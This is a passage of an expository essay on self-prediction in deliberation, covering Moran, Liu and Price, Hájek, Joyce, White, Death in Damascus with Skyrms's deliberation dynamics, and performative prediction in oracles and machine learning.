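To reach a stronger conclusion, Liu and Price turn to Moran's work on self-knowledge. The diner searches her memory if someone asks whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, but she looks out of the window if someone asks whether she believes that it is raining now. She answers the second question, which is about her state of mind, by thinking about the weather. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to the thing the belief is about.

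Moran thinks the same is true of action. When the waiter asks the diner what she will drink, she thinks about the food and the wines, and doesn't go over her past orders to predict her answer. She answers "what will I do?" by asking "what shall I do?" Once she has decided, she knows what she will drink and can tell the waiter. Moran calls this the deliberative route to knowledge about oneself, and contrasts it with the theoretical route, which relies on evidence. He thinks a person can't take only the theoretical route, because someone who treated all her beliefs as data about herself would have no beliefs of her own for the data to be about.

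The bed and breakfast example shows how the two routes differ. The owner can sensibly ask her guest both "Will you have toast today?" and "Do you expect to order toast tomorrow?" He answers the first with a decision and the second with a forecast. Suppose she asks instead, "Will you have toast today, and do you expect to order toast today?" The guest may be unable to think about both at once. His expectation may also be changing too quickly to be worth reporting, or his answer to the first half may make the second half trivial. Liu and Price regard these as practical difficulties. On Moran's view there is also a difficulty that no gadget could remove, because for someone who is deciding, the second half repeats the first.

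Hájek has heard many versions of this thought, including that deliberating and predicting are like the two ways of seeing the duck-rabbit drawing, which nobody can see both ways at once. He replies that a person can have a credence without attending to it. The diner still believes that Paris is in France while she reads the menu. He adds that committees also deliberate, and people readily ascribe credences to them, although a committee has no experience that could switch between duck and rabbit.

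Moran's point and Hájek's are compatible. Transparency implies that the diner can't give the waiter her order by consulting her record, because that would be a forecast and he asked for a decision. It doesn't imply that she no longer knows what her record shows. Liu and Price accept this, and allow that a deliberator may keep a credence she formed earlier. They rule out only using evidence to form a credence about a choice while making it.

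### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce, a critic of the thesis, holds that an intention is partly a belief about what one will do, as Liu and Price explain in their paper on Ramsey and Joyce. Suppose the diner begins evenly divided. She remembers that she is having fish, so the white starts to look better, and she becomes more confident that she will decide on it. Her confidence rises further as she keeps thinking, and when she is certain that she will decide on the white, she has decided on it.

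Normally this would be wishful thinking, like becoming more confident of rain because rain would be nice. But a belief about one's own decision can make itself true. The more confident the diner becomes that she will choose the white, the more likely she is to choose it, so each increase in her confidence supplies its own evidence. Joyce takes this idea from the philosopher David Velleman, who uses the term "epistemic freedom" to mean that a person may believe whichever of two things she likes if believing either would make it true.

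Joyce derives from this what he calls the evidential autonomy thesis, that a person who is deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. The thesis covers only the choice she is making now, and only if the result depends on her decision alone. It doesn't justify ignoring her past behavior when she thinks about what she will do next Tuesday. In engineering, *Shaking the foundations* (2021) reaches a related conclusion, that machines that act can learn from the effects of their actions but not from the actions themselves.

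Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilment is enough to justify the thesis. They imagine a coin with a sentence printed on each face, one stating that the coin landed heads and the other that it landed tails. The sentence that lands face up is true because it landed face up. But a gambler who knows the coin is biased has good evidence about the result before the toss, and would be foolish to ignore it. If the diner is free to ignore her record, that must be because she is the one choosing, and they think transparency explains why that matters. Once she starts to deliberate, she is no longer following the evidence about herself, so she cannot fit her belief to it.

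Liu and Price use the same idea to explain another of Joyce's claims, that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." One objection is that a diner might order the red to prove her own forecast right, which isn't an absurd motive. They answer that her reason would then be that she had made the forecast, and she could have that reason even if she no longer believed it. Her present credence can't be her reason, because it has to come from the choice she has not yet made. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* is less sure that such reasoning is always fallacious, and allows that a person's earlier beliefs about how he will act might properly affect his decision.

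### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price argue that Joyce hardly disagrees with Ramsey and Levi. Ramsey counts something as a belief only if it responds to evidence, so for him the diner's growing inclination towards the white is an intention, and she has no belief about her order until she has made up her mind. Joyce calls the same inclination a special, self-supporting kind of partial belief. Both think she is making something true rather than finding out whether it is true. They also deny that the inclination gives her a reason to choose the white, and accept that she can forecast next Tuesday's wine in the normal way.

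They seem to be right about Joyce. If the diner says "I'm about 70% towards the red", she may only mean that she is leaning that way, and it makes little difference whether a theory treats that leaning as a belief or an intention.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same vocabulary. Ratoff (2024) argues that practical reasoning is just predicting one's own actions from evidence, and that intentions are beliefs about what one will do. This sounds like Joyce's view, but Joyce allows a deliberator to ignore the evidence about what she will do.

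It also doesn't settle what a deliberator may do with a credence that comes from her record. Hájek describes someone who has long been weighing job offers from two universities when one dean adds $10,000 to the salary. Hájek finds it natural to say that she is now more likely to take that job, even though she is still deciding. A defender of the thesis can say that the job has become more attractive, not that she is more likely to take it. But suppose her landlord needs to know by Friday how likely she is to leave, and she won't have decided by then. She has to give him a number, and the best one she can give will draw on how she has chosen before and which way she is leaning now.

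If option-credences are "muted", as Price suggests, she has nothing to tell the landlord. If Hájek is right, she has an ordinary credence that she can use for every purpose except choosing the job. Price and Hájek disagree here about what it is rational for her to do. Liu and Price could reply that she stops deliberating about the job while she answers the landlord and resumes afterwards. That may well be right, but then the thesis rules out only forecasts made while weighing the offers, and a deliberator can still make a forecast whenever she pauses.

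### Choices that are hard to carry out

All of this treats ordering wine as a typical choice, but Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that case is too easy to be interesting. Once the diner has decided on the red, hardly anything can stop her from drinking it. Vavova borrows a harder case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. Someone is thinking of running a marathon, which would take months of training, and she has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. Believing she will keep this one goes against the evidence, but if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. People who marry or give up smoking are in the same position, so Vavova thinks a ban on predicting one's own choices might be justified even if it does some damage to probability theory.

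A second runner always keeps her resolutions but needs a place in the race, which she has a 30% chance of winning in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. Vavova argues that the runners themselves should think about their 30% differently, because the first can decide to keep training but the second can't decide to win a lottery. If the first runner treats her 30% like lottery odds, she is treating something that is up to her as if it weren't, and may cause her own failure.

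Hájek has a standard answer to arguments of this kind. If predicting a person's choice meant denying that she is a free agent, her friends would deny it whenever they predicted what she would do, and surely they don't. Vavova accepts the consequence. She thinks that the bookmaker does disregard the runner's agency, but that this is harmless because the bookmaker only wants to know what will happen and doesn't have to decide what to do.

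But Vavova does not want the runner to forget the number. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try to quit alone, in a stressful month, and fail for that reason. So a deliberator needs some attitude to the statistics, and Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction without ruling it out. She sketches two ways of avoiding a gap. In the first, the runner accepts that her chance of success is 30% but is more confident than that, because the matter is up to her. In the second, she keeps the 30% but treats it as weaker evidence than a lottery's odds.

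The first suggestion looks like a mistake, because the 30% already comes from resolutions that were up to her. If a hundred people with the same record all raised their confidence to 50%, about thirty of them would still finish their training, unless the extra confidence itself made a difference. The second suggestion is more promising, as the smoker example shows. The 30% describes how often the runner succeeds when she does things her usual way. If she finds a training partner or chooses an easier race, the old figure may no longer apply, whereas nothing she does will change the lottery. She needs conditional credences, such as how likely she is to finish if she trains with a friend. As with the diner's two wines, these can guide her even if she has no fixed view of which plan she will adopt.

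### Predicting one's own failings

The runner's problem is that a later self may give up. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, separates that problem from the one that worried Spohn and Levi. He agrees with them about the choice a person is making now. Suppose someone is wondering whether to get out of bed, and he takes the fact that he will probably stay there as a reason to get up. If it persuades him, he will probably not stay in bed, so he no longer has that reason. But this argument doesn't apply to predictions about what he will do later, and White thinks imperfect people need those.

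His main example is a phone call on Mother's Day. The best thing would be to ring your mother and be kind to her. But you expect from experience that you will say something cruel if you call, so perhaps you should send an email. Suppose a kind call is worth 10, an email 6 and a cruel call −10, and there is a 30% chance that you will be kind if you call.

Call: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4

Email: 6

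On these numbers you should ring only if you are more than 80% sure of being kind.

Marušić would call this "epistemic evasion", because how you speak to your mother is up to you. On this view, you should decide to be kind instead of consulting the evidence as if your own conduct were the weather. White answers that you can make the prediction without denying your responsibility. You are only accepting that you can't settle the matter now, because you expect to abandon any resolution you make before dialling. If you are cruel, that will still be your choice, and you will be to blame.

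White's answer fits the contrast between rulings and reports. A person has authority over the conduct she can settle by deciding now. She can settle whether to dial, and a forecast that she will dial can't settle it for her. She can't yet settle how she will behave ten minutes into the call, so there she is closer to a well-informed observer of herself.

Yet White doesn't always favour the option with the highest expected value. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret, and Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that he will let it out eventually, so he may as well tell it tonight, when it would impress the popular crowd. Say that keeping the secret for ever is worth 10, telling it tonight 3 and telling it later 0. If Pierre has only a 10% chance of keeping it, trying to do so has an expected value of 1, and by that calculation he should tell it tonight. White thinks this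 is plainly an excuse. He counts a reason in favour of a second-best option only if it isn't also a reason for preferring that option to the best one. "An email won't hurt her" is a reason to prefer the email to a cruel call, but not to a kind one, so it counts. "It would impress people" is a reason for telling the secret tonight rather than later, but it is also a reason for telling it rather than keeping it, so it doesn't count.

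In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson reply with a case where this limit gives the wrong result. A billionaire will make a huge gift to charity if you train for a marathon and finish it. You doubt you would keep up the training, and registering would mean missing your child's piano recital. The recital is a reason to decline whether or not you would finish, so under White's rule it can't support declining at all, which Schwenkler and Bierson find incredible.

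They think Pierre's mistake has nothing to do with predicting himself. A promise or a right rules out certain reasons for acting, much as the rules of chess forbid certain moves, and wanting to impress people is not the kind of reason that could justify betraying a friend. The betrayal would be no more justified if Pierre expected somebody else to let the secret out. Similarly, a person shouldn't steal something small to prevent a bigger theft, whether by a stranger or by himself.

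Schwenkler and Bierson also ask why people should take other people's weaknesses into account but not their own. Suppose a man with a record of losing his nerve is offered a well-paid job as a firefighter, and knows that the person who would otherwise get it is much braver. If he were advising a friend with the same record, he would mention it. It would be strange if he had to ignore it when deciding for himself. He can decide today whether to take the job, but he can't decide today to be brave in a fire next year. To predict whether he will be, he has only the evidence that anyone else would use.

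## A fugitive who expects to be predicted

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) describes a man who, unlike the diner, can't ignore a forecast of his own choice. He runs into Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." That night the man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) traces versions of the story back to at least the ninth century.

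Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by adding an appointment book. Death filled it in weeks ago using highly reliable predictions, and the man will die if and only if it names the city he is in tomorrow. He knows all this and must choose a city tonight. Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses, survival is worth 10 to him and death 0, and the journey to Aleppo reduces the value of either outcome by 1.

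### Two ways to value the journey

In evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey developed, the value of an act is the value of the news that one has done it. Whether the fugitive learned that he had gone to Aleppo or that he had stayed in Damascus, he would be 90% sure that Death was in the same city.

Aleppo: 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0

Damascus: 0.1 × 10 = 1

On this theory he should stay, and he can work that out without asking how likely he is to go.

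Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about. The book is already written, so nothing he does tonight can change it. He should therefore take his present credences about which city it names and use the same ones for both options. But those credences depend on what he expects to do. If p is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, then

P(the book names Aleppo) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

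P(the book names Damascus) = 0.9 − 0.8p

and the causal values of his options are

Aleppo: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 1 = 8 − 8p

Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

When he leans clearly towards one city, the other looks better. If he is 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, going is worth 0.8 and staying is worth 8.2. If he is only 10% sure, going is worth 7.2 and staying is worth 1.8. The two are equal, at 4.5 each, when the probability that he will go is 7/16, or about 44%.

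Newcomb's problem, which is better known, also involves a predictor but differs from this case. The predictor has put $10 in a closed box only if she expected the chooser to take that box alone, and a second box holds $1 in any case. As the chooser becomes more confident that he will take both boxes, he becomes more confident that the closed one is empty. But its contents are fixed, so by the causal calculation taking both is always worth $1 more than taking the closed box alone. His forecast of his own act therefore changes how much he expects to win but not which act is better.

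The fugitive's trouble doesn't require a predictor either. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2008) adapts an example by the philosopher Andy Egan in which Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance he is one, so pressing has a causal value of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. But he also thinks that only someone who was probably a psychopath would press it. Once he is sure he will press it, his credence that he is one rises to 0.9, and the value of pressing falls to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89.

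### Deliberation as a series of forecasts

The American philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a theory of deliberation for cases like these, most fully in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The deliberator starts in what Skyrms calls a state of indecision, with a credence that he will choose each option. He works out what each option is worth given those credences, raises his credence in the better one, and recalculates the values.

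Pacuit's lecture slides, *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, give Skyrms's reason why the fugitive shouldn't just act on his first calculation. It would be incoherent for him to stop deliberating while he thinks that what he learns by continuing might change his decision.

Many rules for revising the credences would do, provided that they "seek the good", in Skyrms's phrase. The rule may raise the credence of an option only if that option is better than the status quo, which is the average value of the options weighted by his present credences in them. It must also raise the total credence of all the options that are better than the status quo. The online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* uses a rule of this kind called Nash dynamics. With two options, let e be the amount by which the better one beats the status quo. Then

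new credence in the better option = (k × old credence + e) / (k + e)

where a larger k makes the deliberator revise more cautiously.

Suppose that k is 5 and the fugitive starts with a credence of 0.1 in going to Aleppo. The status quo is worth 0.1 × 7.2 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.34. Going to Aleppo is worth 7.2, which is 4.86 more. His new credence in Aleppo is (0.5 + 4.86) / (5 + 4.86) = 0.54. This is past the point of balance, so staying now looks better, and his credence in Aleppo falls at the next step.

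| Step | Credence in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of staying | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 7.20 | 1.80 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0.544 | 3.65 | 5.35 | 4.43 |
| 2 | 0.459 | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.51 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 4.44 | 4.56 | 4.51 |

After that he moves towards 7/16 in smaller and smaller steps. At 7/16 the two cities are equally good, so he has no reason to revise further.

The fugitive doesn't always settle. If k is 1, each revision overshoots so far that he ends up swinging between about 0.13 and 0.83 forever. Armendt notes that step-by-step rules can oscillate like this, but that in the fugitive's case a deliberator will settle if he changes his mind continuously or if his revisions shrink suitably over time.

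Hájek thinks Skyrms's theory counts strongly against the crowding-out thesis. In that theory, deliberation consists largely of revising option-credences, so it can hardly drive them out. Hájek adds that Skyrms can use the same process to derive the equilibria of game theory from the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility.

### What the fugitive has when he stops

At the resting point the fugitive has a credence of 7/16 that he will go to Aleppo, but he must still be in one city or the other tomorrow. Philosophers interpret his position in two main ways.

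Arntzenius takes the first approach. He starts from a maxim, named after Edith Piaf's song, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Johnny breaks it whether he decides to press the button or not, because he will wish he had decided otherwise as soon as he takes his decision into account. Arntzenius therefore lets him make a "mixed decision". In game theory this usually means choosing to do each act with a certain probability, but Arntzenius suggests that it only means having certain credences in one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. Johnny's deliberation ends with a credence of 10/99, or about 10%, that he will press the button. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11, and pressing is worth exactly 0, the same as not pressing.

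On this reading, decision theory assesses a person's credences in his acts and does not assess whether the acts themselves are rational. Arntzenius calls this "admittedly an odd view" and is not entirely convinced by it. One odd result is that the fugitive finishes deliberating with a forecast, a 44% chance that he will go to Aleppo, but no decision, so he cannot tell the camel seller whether he is going.

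The second reading treats the resting point as a state of indecision that some chance process then resolves, as if the fugitive had an inner coin weighted 7 to 9. Schwarz, a philosopher who discusses the case on his blog, contrasts this with the view that indecision is just a matter of credences, and notes that Skyrms sometimes writes as if that view were right. Asked what the man should do in Gibbard and Harper's version, Schwarz replies, "I'm not sure."

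The fugitive's expected result differs greatly between the readings. If he has only a credence, and Death predicts where he will actually go, he still thinks Death has a 90% chance of finding him. He also has a 7/16 chance of paying for the journey, so his average result is 10 × 0.1 − 7/16 ≈ 0.56, even though he values each city at 4.5. If an inner coin decides and Death can't foresee how it will land, his destination is no longer evidence of what is written in the book, and his average result is 4.5.

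The second reading is therefore attractive, but it may change the problem. Armendt warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it. He cites a version by Paul Weirich in which, if the man left the choice to chance, Death would know, abandon the appointment and hunt him down wherever he was.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed offers the man a real coin. For a small fee he can let a fair toss decide where he goes, and Death can't predict the toss. Suppose that the fee is 0.1. The causal value of tossing is

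½ × (8 − 8p) + ½ × (1 + 8p) − 0.1 = 4.4

whatever the value of p. The better of the two cities is always worth at least 4.5, so by the causal calculation he should never pay. Yet people who toss the coin survive half the time, and people who choose for themselves survive one time in ten. By the evidential calculation the coin is worth 4.4 and staying only 1.

In *Dicing with death* (2017), Schwarz replies that this objection, like most supposed counterexamples to causal decision theory, neglects how deliberation changes the fugitive's credences. If he became more inclined to stay in Damascus, Aleppo would look better, so he can't settle on either city. He can stop deliberating only when he is exactly undecided between them and certain not to toss the coin. This correctly describes where the theory leads, but it doesn't make refusing to pay for the coin look much wiser. A defender has to say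 that the poor record of those who choose for themselves is no reason to pay, because the book is already written and, by the fugitive's own credences, the coin would not improve his chances. Defenders of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem say much the same about the people who take one box and end up richer.

### Whether to wait for the resting point

Suppose the last caravan leaves when the fugitive has taken only one step of deliberation and his credence in Aleppo is 0.54. Armendt thinks the fugitive should act on the values he has at that moment, which favour staying by 5.35 to 3.65. On Armendt's view, causal decision theory gives the right answer for a person's credences at each stage, and the person doesn't have to reach a resting point first.

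Armendt uses this to answer Egan, who thinks that pressing the button, like the similar options in his other examples, is clearly irrational, and that causal decision theory is wrong to recommend it. Armendt replies that the theory recommends pressing only while Johnny thinks he is unlikely to press. Once Johnny expects to press, it recommends refraining. Armendt thinks Egan's intuition comes from stopping at that step for no stated reason. If Johnny continued reasoning, he would expect to refrain, and pressing would look good again.

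Joyce and Arntzenius give the resting point a special status. Joyce argues that before acting, a person should use all the relevant information he can get without losing anything by it. Each calculation gives the fugitive new information about what he will do, so his values are fit to guide him only when they stop changing. Arntzenius goes further, saying that an ideally rational person is always at the resting point and that the steps only show the rest of us that it exists. The caravan complicates both views, because they assume that a person loses nothing by thinking longer. Armendt points out that he usually does lose something, and that Joyce would probably agree that he may then stop early.

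All three give nearly the same practical advice. The options are tied at the resting point, so someone who recognizes this kind of case may as well pick one without doing the arithmetic. This is helpful in real cases, where nobody could work out a figure like 7/16. But the tie lasts only until he picks. If he picks Aleppo and becomes certain that he will go, he thinks going is worth 0 and staying 9. If he picks Damascus, he thinks staying is worth 1 and going 8. Armendt accepts this foreseeable regret because the fugitive would face it whichever city he picked.

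The regret could cost him money. The entry *Death in Damascus* on the forum LessWrong adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the man survives. Suppose Death is almost never wrong and the man currently thinks each city equally likely to be in the book. He values the ticket at $5.50, so he buys it. Once he has settled on a city, he expects to die there, so he sells the ticket back for a cent and loses 99 cents. The entry presents this as a problem for someone who doesn't revise his beliefs while deciding, but a fugitive who had revised them until he was evenly divided would buy the ticket for the same reason. He could avoid the loss by foreseeing the resale and refusing to buy. Still, the resale counts against the resting point, because it shows that he can expect to abandon the beliefs he holds there as soon as he acts on them.

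Skyrms's process can also settle on the worse of two stable outcomes, an objection Schwarz raises in *Back to ratificationism?* (2014). Suppose that instead of Death, a benefactor has left a gift worth 10 in whichever city she predicted the man would choose. With the same reliability and cost of travel as before, Aleppo is now worth 8p and Damascus 9 − 8p. If his initial credence in going to Aleppo is above 9/16, going there looks better, which makes him more confident that he will go, which makes going look better still. He ends up certain of Aleppo, which is then worth 8. If he starts below 9/16, he ends up certain of Damascus, which is then worth 9. A person who compared the two end points and jumped to the better one would do better, though Schwarz observes that the jump would not be a response to evidence, whereas each of Skyrms's revisions is.

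Other recent papers keep this approach but change its details. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's solution calculates expected utility in the wrong way for many of Egan's cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, applies this kind of deliberation to people who dislike risk, using Lara Buchak's theory, which lets them give extra weight to bad results. Risk aversion could explain some of Egan's intuition. For example, if Johnny squares the probability of the better result before weighing that result, he settles at a credence of about 5% instead of about 10%.

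### Whether the theory needs the forecast

To compare his options by the causal calculation, the fugitive seems to need a credence in his own act, contrary to the uselessness argument that a deliberator never needs one. Without p he knows only that Aleppo is worth between 0 and 8 and Damascus between 1 and 9. Hájek argues from such cases that causal decision theory requires option-credences. If a person's acts are correlated with facts that affect the result but that he can't influence, he can't have credences in those facts without having credences in his acts.

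Levi accepts the connection and draws the opposite conclusion. He argues mainly from Newcomb's problem, where standard expected utility theory differs from causal decision theory only if the chooser has a probability for each prediction given his choice. The predictor's reliability gives only the probability of each choice given the prediction. To get the reverse, the chooser also needs unconditional probabilities for the predictions, and these, together with the predictor's reliability, imply probabilities for his own acts. Since Levi thinks a deliberator should not have such probabilities, he denies that these cases are proper decision problems, or that causal decision theory conflicts with its rivals in them. He concludes that the crowding-out thesis is incompatible with both causal decision theory and Jeffrey's theory. He would keep theories that use only the probabilities of results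 given each act. For the fugitive, these theories give the same values as the evidential calculation, 0 for Aleppo and 1 for Damascus, neither of which depends on p.

Joyce replies that nothing in causal decision theory forces people to predict their own acts. He is right about the formula, which multiplies values by credences about the book and has no term for the act's own probability. Suppose a servant who has glimpsed the book persuades the fugitive that there is a 55% chance that it names Damascus. He can then work out that each city is worth 4.5 without thinking about where he will go. But he also believes that the book is 90% reliable, and the two beliefs together imply that

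p = (0.45 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 7/16

just as the diner's credence that she would enjoy her wine fixed her credence in the red. To avoid the forecast he would have to stop treating his choice as evidence about the book, and then he would no longer be in Gibbard and Harper's case. So the theory doesn't force him to predict himself, but his own beliefs about Death do.

Levi challenges anyone who says that causal decision theory is compatible with the crowding-out thesis to explain how it can ever disagree with Savage's theory, which assigns no probabilities to acts. If it never does, he asks, "why all the fuss?" Joyce can decline the challenge because he rejects the thesis. He thinks people must have credences in their acts to see those acts as under their control. The fugitive has to be certain that he will go to Aleppo if he decides to, and Joyce argues that the fugitive can't have this conditional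 credence without an unconditional credence in the decision. Liu and Price follow Ramsey in answering that a conditional credence doesn't require an unconditional one.

The case for option-credences here is therefore strong only for someone who accepts causal decision theory. Someone who follows the evidential calculation can tell the fugitive to stay in Damascus without considering p. But for a causal decision theorist, Price's suggestion that option-credences are "muted" can't be right as it stands, because changing p from 0.1 to 0.9 changes which city looks better.

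Liu and Price leave the defender of the thesis one more reply. They distinguish deliberation as a whole process from deliberation as a single step within it. After each step, the fugitive can notice which way he now leans, form an ordinary credence about where he will go, and use that credence as evidence about Death in the next step. Ramsey could allow this, because the credence comes after a partial intention and describes it. The fugitive never decides how far to lean by consulting evidence about how far he will lean. On this view, he can keep predicting himself as he deliberates, as long as each prediction is about the leaning he has already formed.

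## A founder who asks an oracle about her own start-up

The fugitive makes his own forecast and can revise it as he thinks, but often someone else makes the forecast and the person it concerns reads it before she acts. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. A high answer brings in money and makes everyone work harder, and a low one does the opposite. Three answers, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, would each become the true chance of success if the oracle announced them.

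Such a forecast is performative, which means that announcing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain: someone who says "I promise" is making a promise and not describing one. The reaction function g gives the new probability, so g(p) is the chance that the start-up will succeed once the oracle has announced p. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after the announcement, so that g(p) = p. In Heitzig's example,

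g(p) = p − (25/36) × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

Between 0 and 1, the product is zero only at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so these are the only self-consistent forecasts. Announcing any other forecast makes it wrong. If the oracle announces 0.4, for example, the chance of success falls to 0.31.

The three self-consistent forecasts differ in what happens when the oracle misses them slightly.

| The oracle announces | The chance of success becomes |
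|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.110 |
| 0.79 | 0.788 |
| 0.81 | 0.812 |
| 0.92 | 0.915 |

Suppose the oracle repeatedly replaces its forecast with the chance that the forecast would produce. The self-consistent forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, because each replacement brings a nearby forecast closer to them. The self-consistent forecast 0.8 is an unstable threshold between them, so an oracle that starts at 0.79 ends up at 0.1 and one that starts at 0.81 ends up at 0.9. The difference depends on the slope of g, which is about 0.49 at 0.1 and 0.79 at 0.9, so small errors shrink, but 1.17 at 0.8, so small errors grow.

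### Whether a self-consistent forecast exists

Some people can make any forecast they see about themselves wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* gives the example of a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, provided they don't see the prediction. Bob is a rebel. If he sees a prediction that gives an action a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if it gives less than 50%, he does. A forecast of 70% therefore makes the probability 0%, and a forecast of 30% makes it 100%.

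The article concludes that three assumptions can't all be true: that some method predicts everything accurately, that Bob always does the opposite of any prediction he reads, and that Bob reads that method's prediction. It compares this to the halting problem in computer science. No program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, because someone could write a program that looks up the answer about itself and does the reverse.

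One response is to deny that Bob can always rebel against a prediction. The article finds this defensible if Bob is predicting himself, since he may be unable to avoid forming an accurate prediction between deciding and acting. It is much less plausible if someone else gives him the prediction. The article therefore leans towards accepting that deliberation limits prediction, including prediction by other people, which the crowding-out thesis doesn't cover. But the argument seems to depend little on Bob's freedom, since a lamp wired to switch on whenever the machine predicts "off" would defeat the machine in the same way.

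Economists had this argument decades earlier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied with a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon with one about elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all argued that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, without jumps.

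For a single probability, the proof is short. Let d(p) = g(p) − p, the amount by which the result exceeds the forecast. If the oracle announces 0, the result can't be below 0, so d(0) is zero or more. If it announces 1, the result can't be above 1, so d(1) is zero or less. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero at some p, where g(p) = p. In the founder's case, g(0) is 0.05 and g(1) is 0.95, so d goes from 0.05 to −0.05. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same proof as a drawing, in which a line from the left side of a square to the right must touch the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper or the square.

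The proof doesn't apply to Bob because his reaction jumps from 1 to 0 at 50%. If his reaction changed gradually, so that a forecast of p made the actual probability 1 − p, then a forecast of 0.5 would be self-consistent. A continuous reaction is more plausible for a crowd than for one person. If a single investor pulls out whenever the forecast is below 0.3, the founder's chances jump at that point, but with a hundred investors who have different cut-offs, her chances change mostly smoothly.

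The 1954 result has limits even where people react smoothly to what they read. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 proof also shows only that a self-consistent forecast exists, not how to find it or how many there are.

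### Models that change their own data

Machine learning usually assumes that the choice of model doesn't change the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and so charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper lets each model produce its own data and defines two ways a model can be good. A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. "Stable" here means only self-consistent, so even the precarious forecast of 0.8 would count as stable.

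Their simplest example is a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. The coin comes up heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 0.5, and raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. A second kind of coin is the mirror image of this one. The first coin's stable forecast is 0.75, because 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75. Its average squared error, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, is 0.1875.

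The optimal forecast is about 0.83. It is wrong, because it makes heads come up only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.183. Exaggerating makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by making the world easier to predict steering, as opposed to learning, which reduces error by fitting the world better.

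Stable models are also easier to recognise than optimal ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining on the data it produced and seeing whether the same model comes back. To check whether it is optimal, she would need to know how every other model would do on data that nobody has collected.

Developers often deal with changing data by retraining. If the coin's forecaster starts at 0.5 and replaces its forecast each time with the frequency it has just observed, it goes to 0.70, 0.74, 0.748 and so on towards 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

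ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the error. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is a half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. One of their examples has the same form as Bob's case. The forecaster announces 1 and observes 0, then announces 0 and observes 1, and so on forever. No forecast is stable, and the optimal one is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5. The founder's case also fails the condition, because the condition guarantees exactly one self-consistent forecast and she has three.

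More recent work relies less on such conditions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster that randomises can always find forecasts that match the results on average, even if people's reactions change abruptly with small changes in the forecast. For example, it could tell Bob 0.5 on half of occasions and 0.499 on the rest. Bob would then act half the time, almost exactly as often as forecast. But he would never act after reading 0.5 and always act after reading 0.499, as anyone who separated the two cases would notice. The guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

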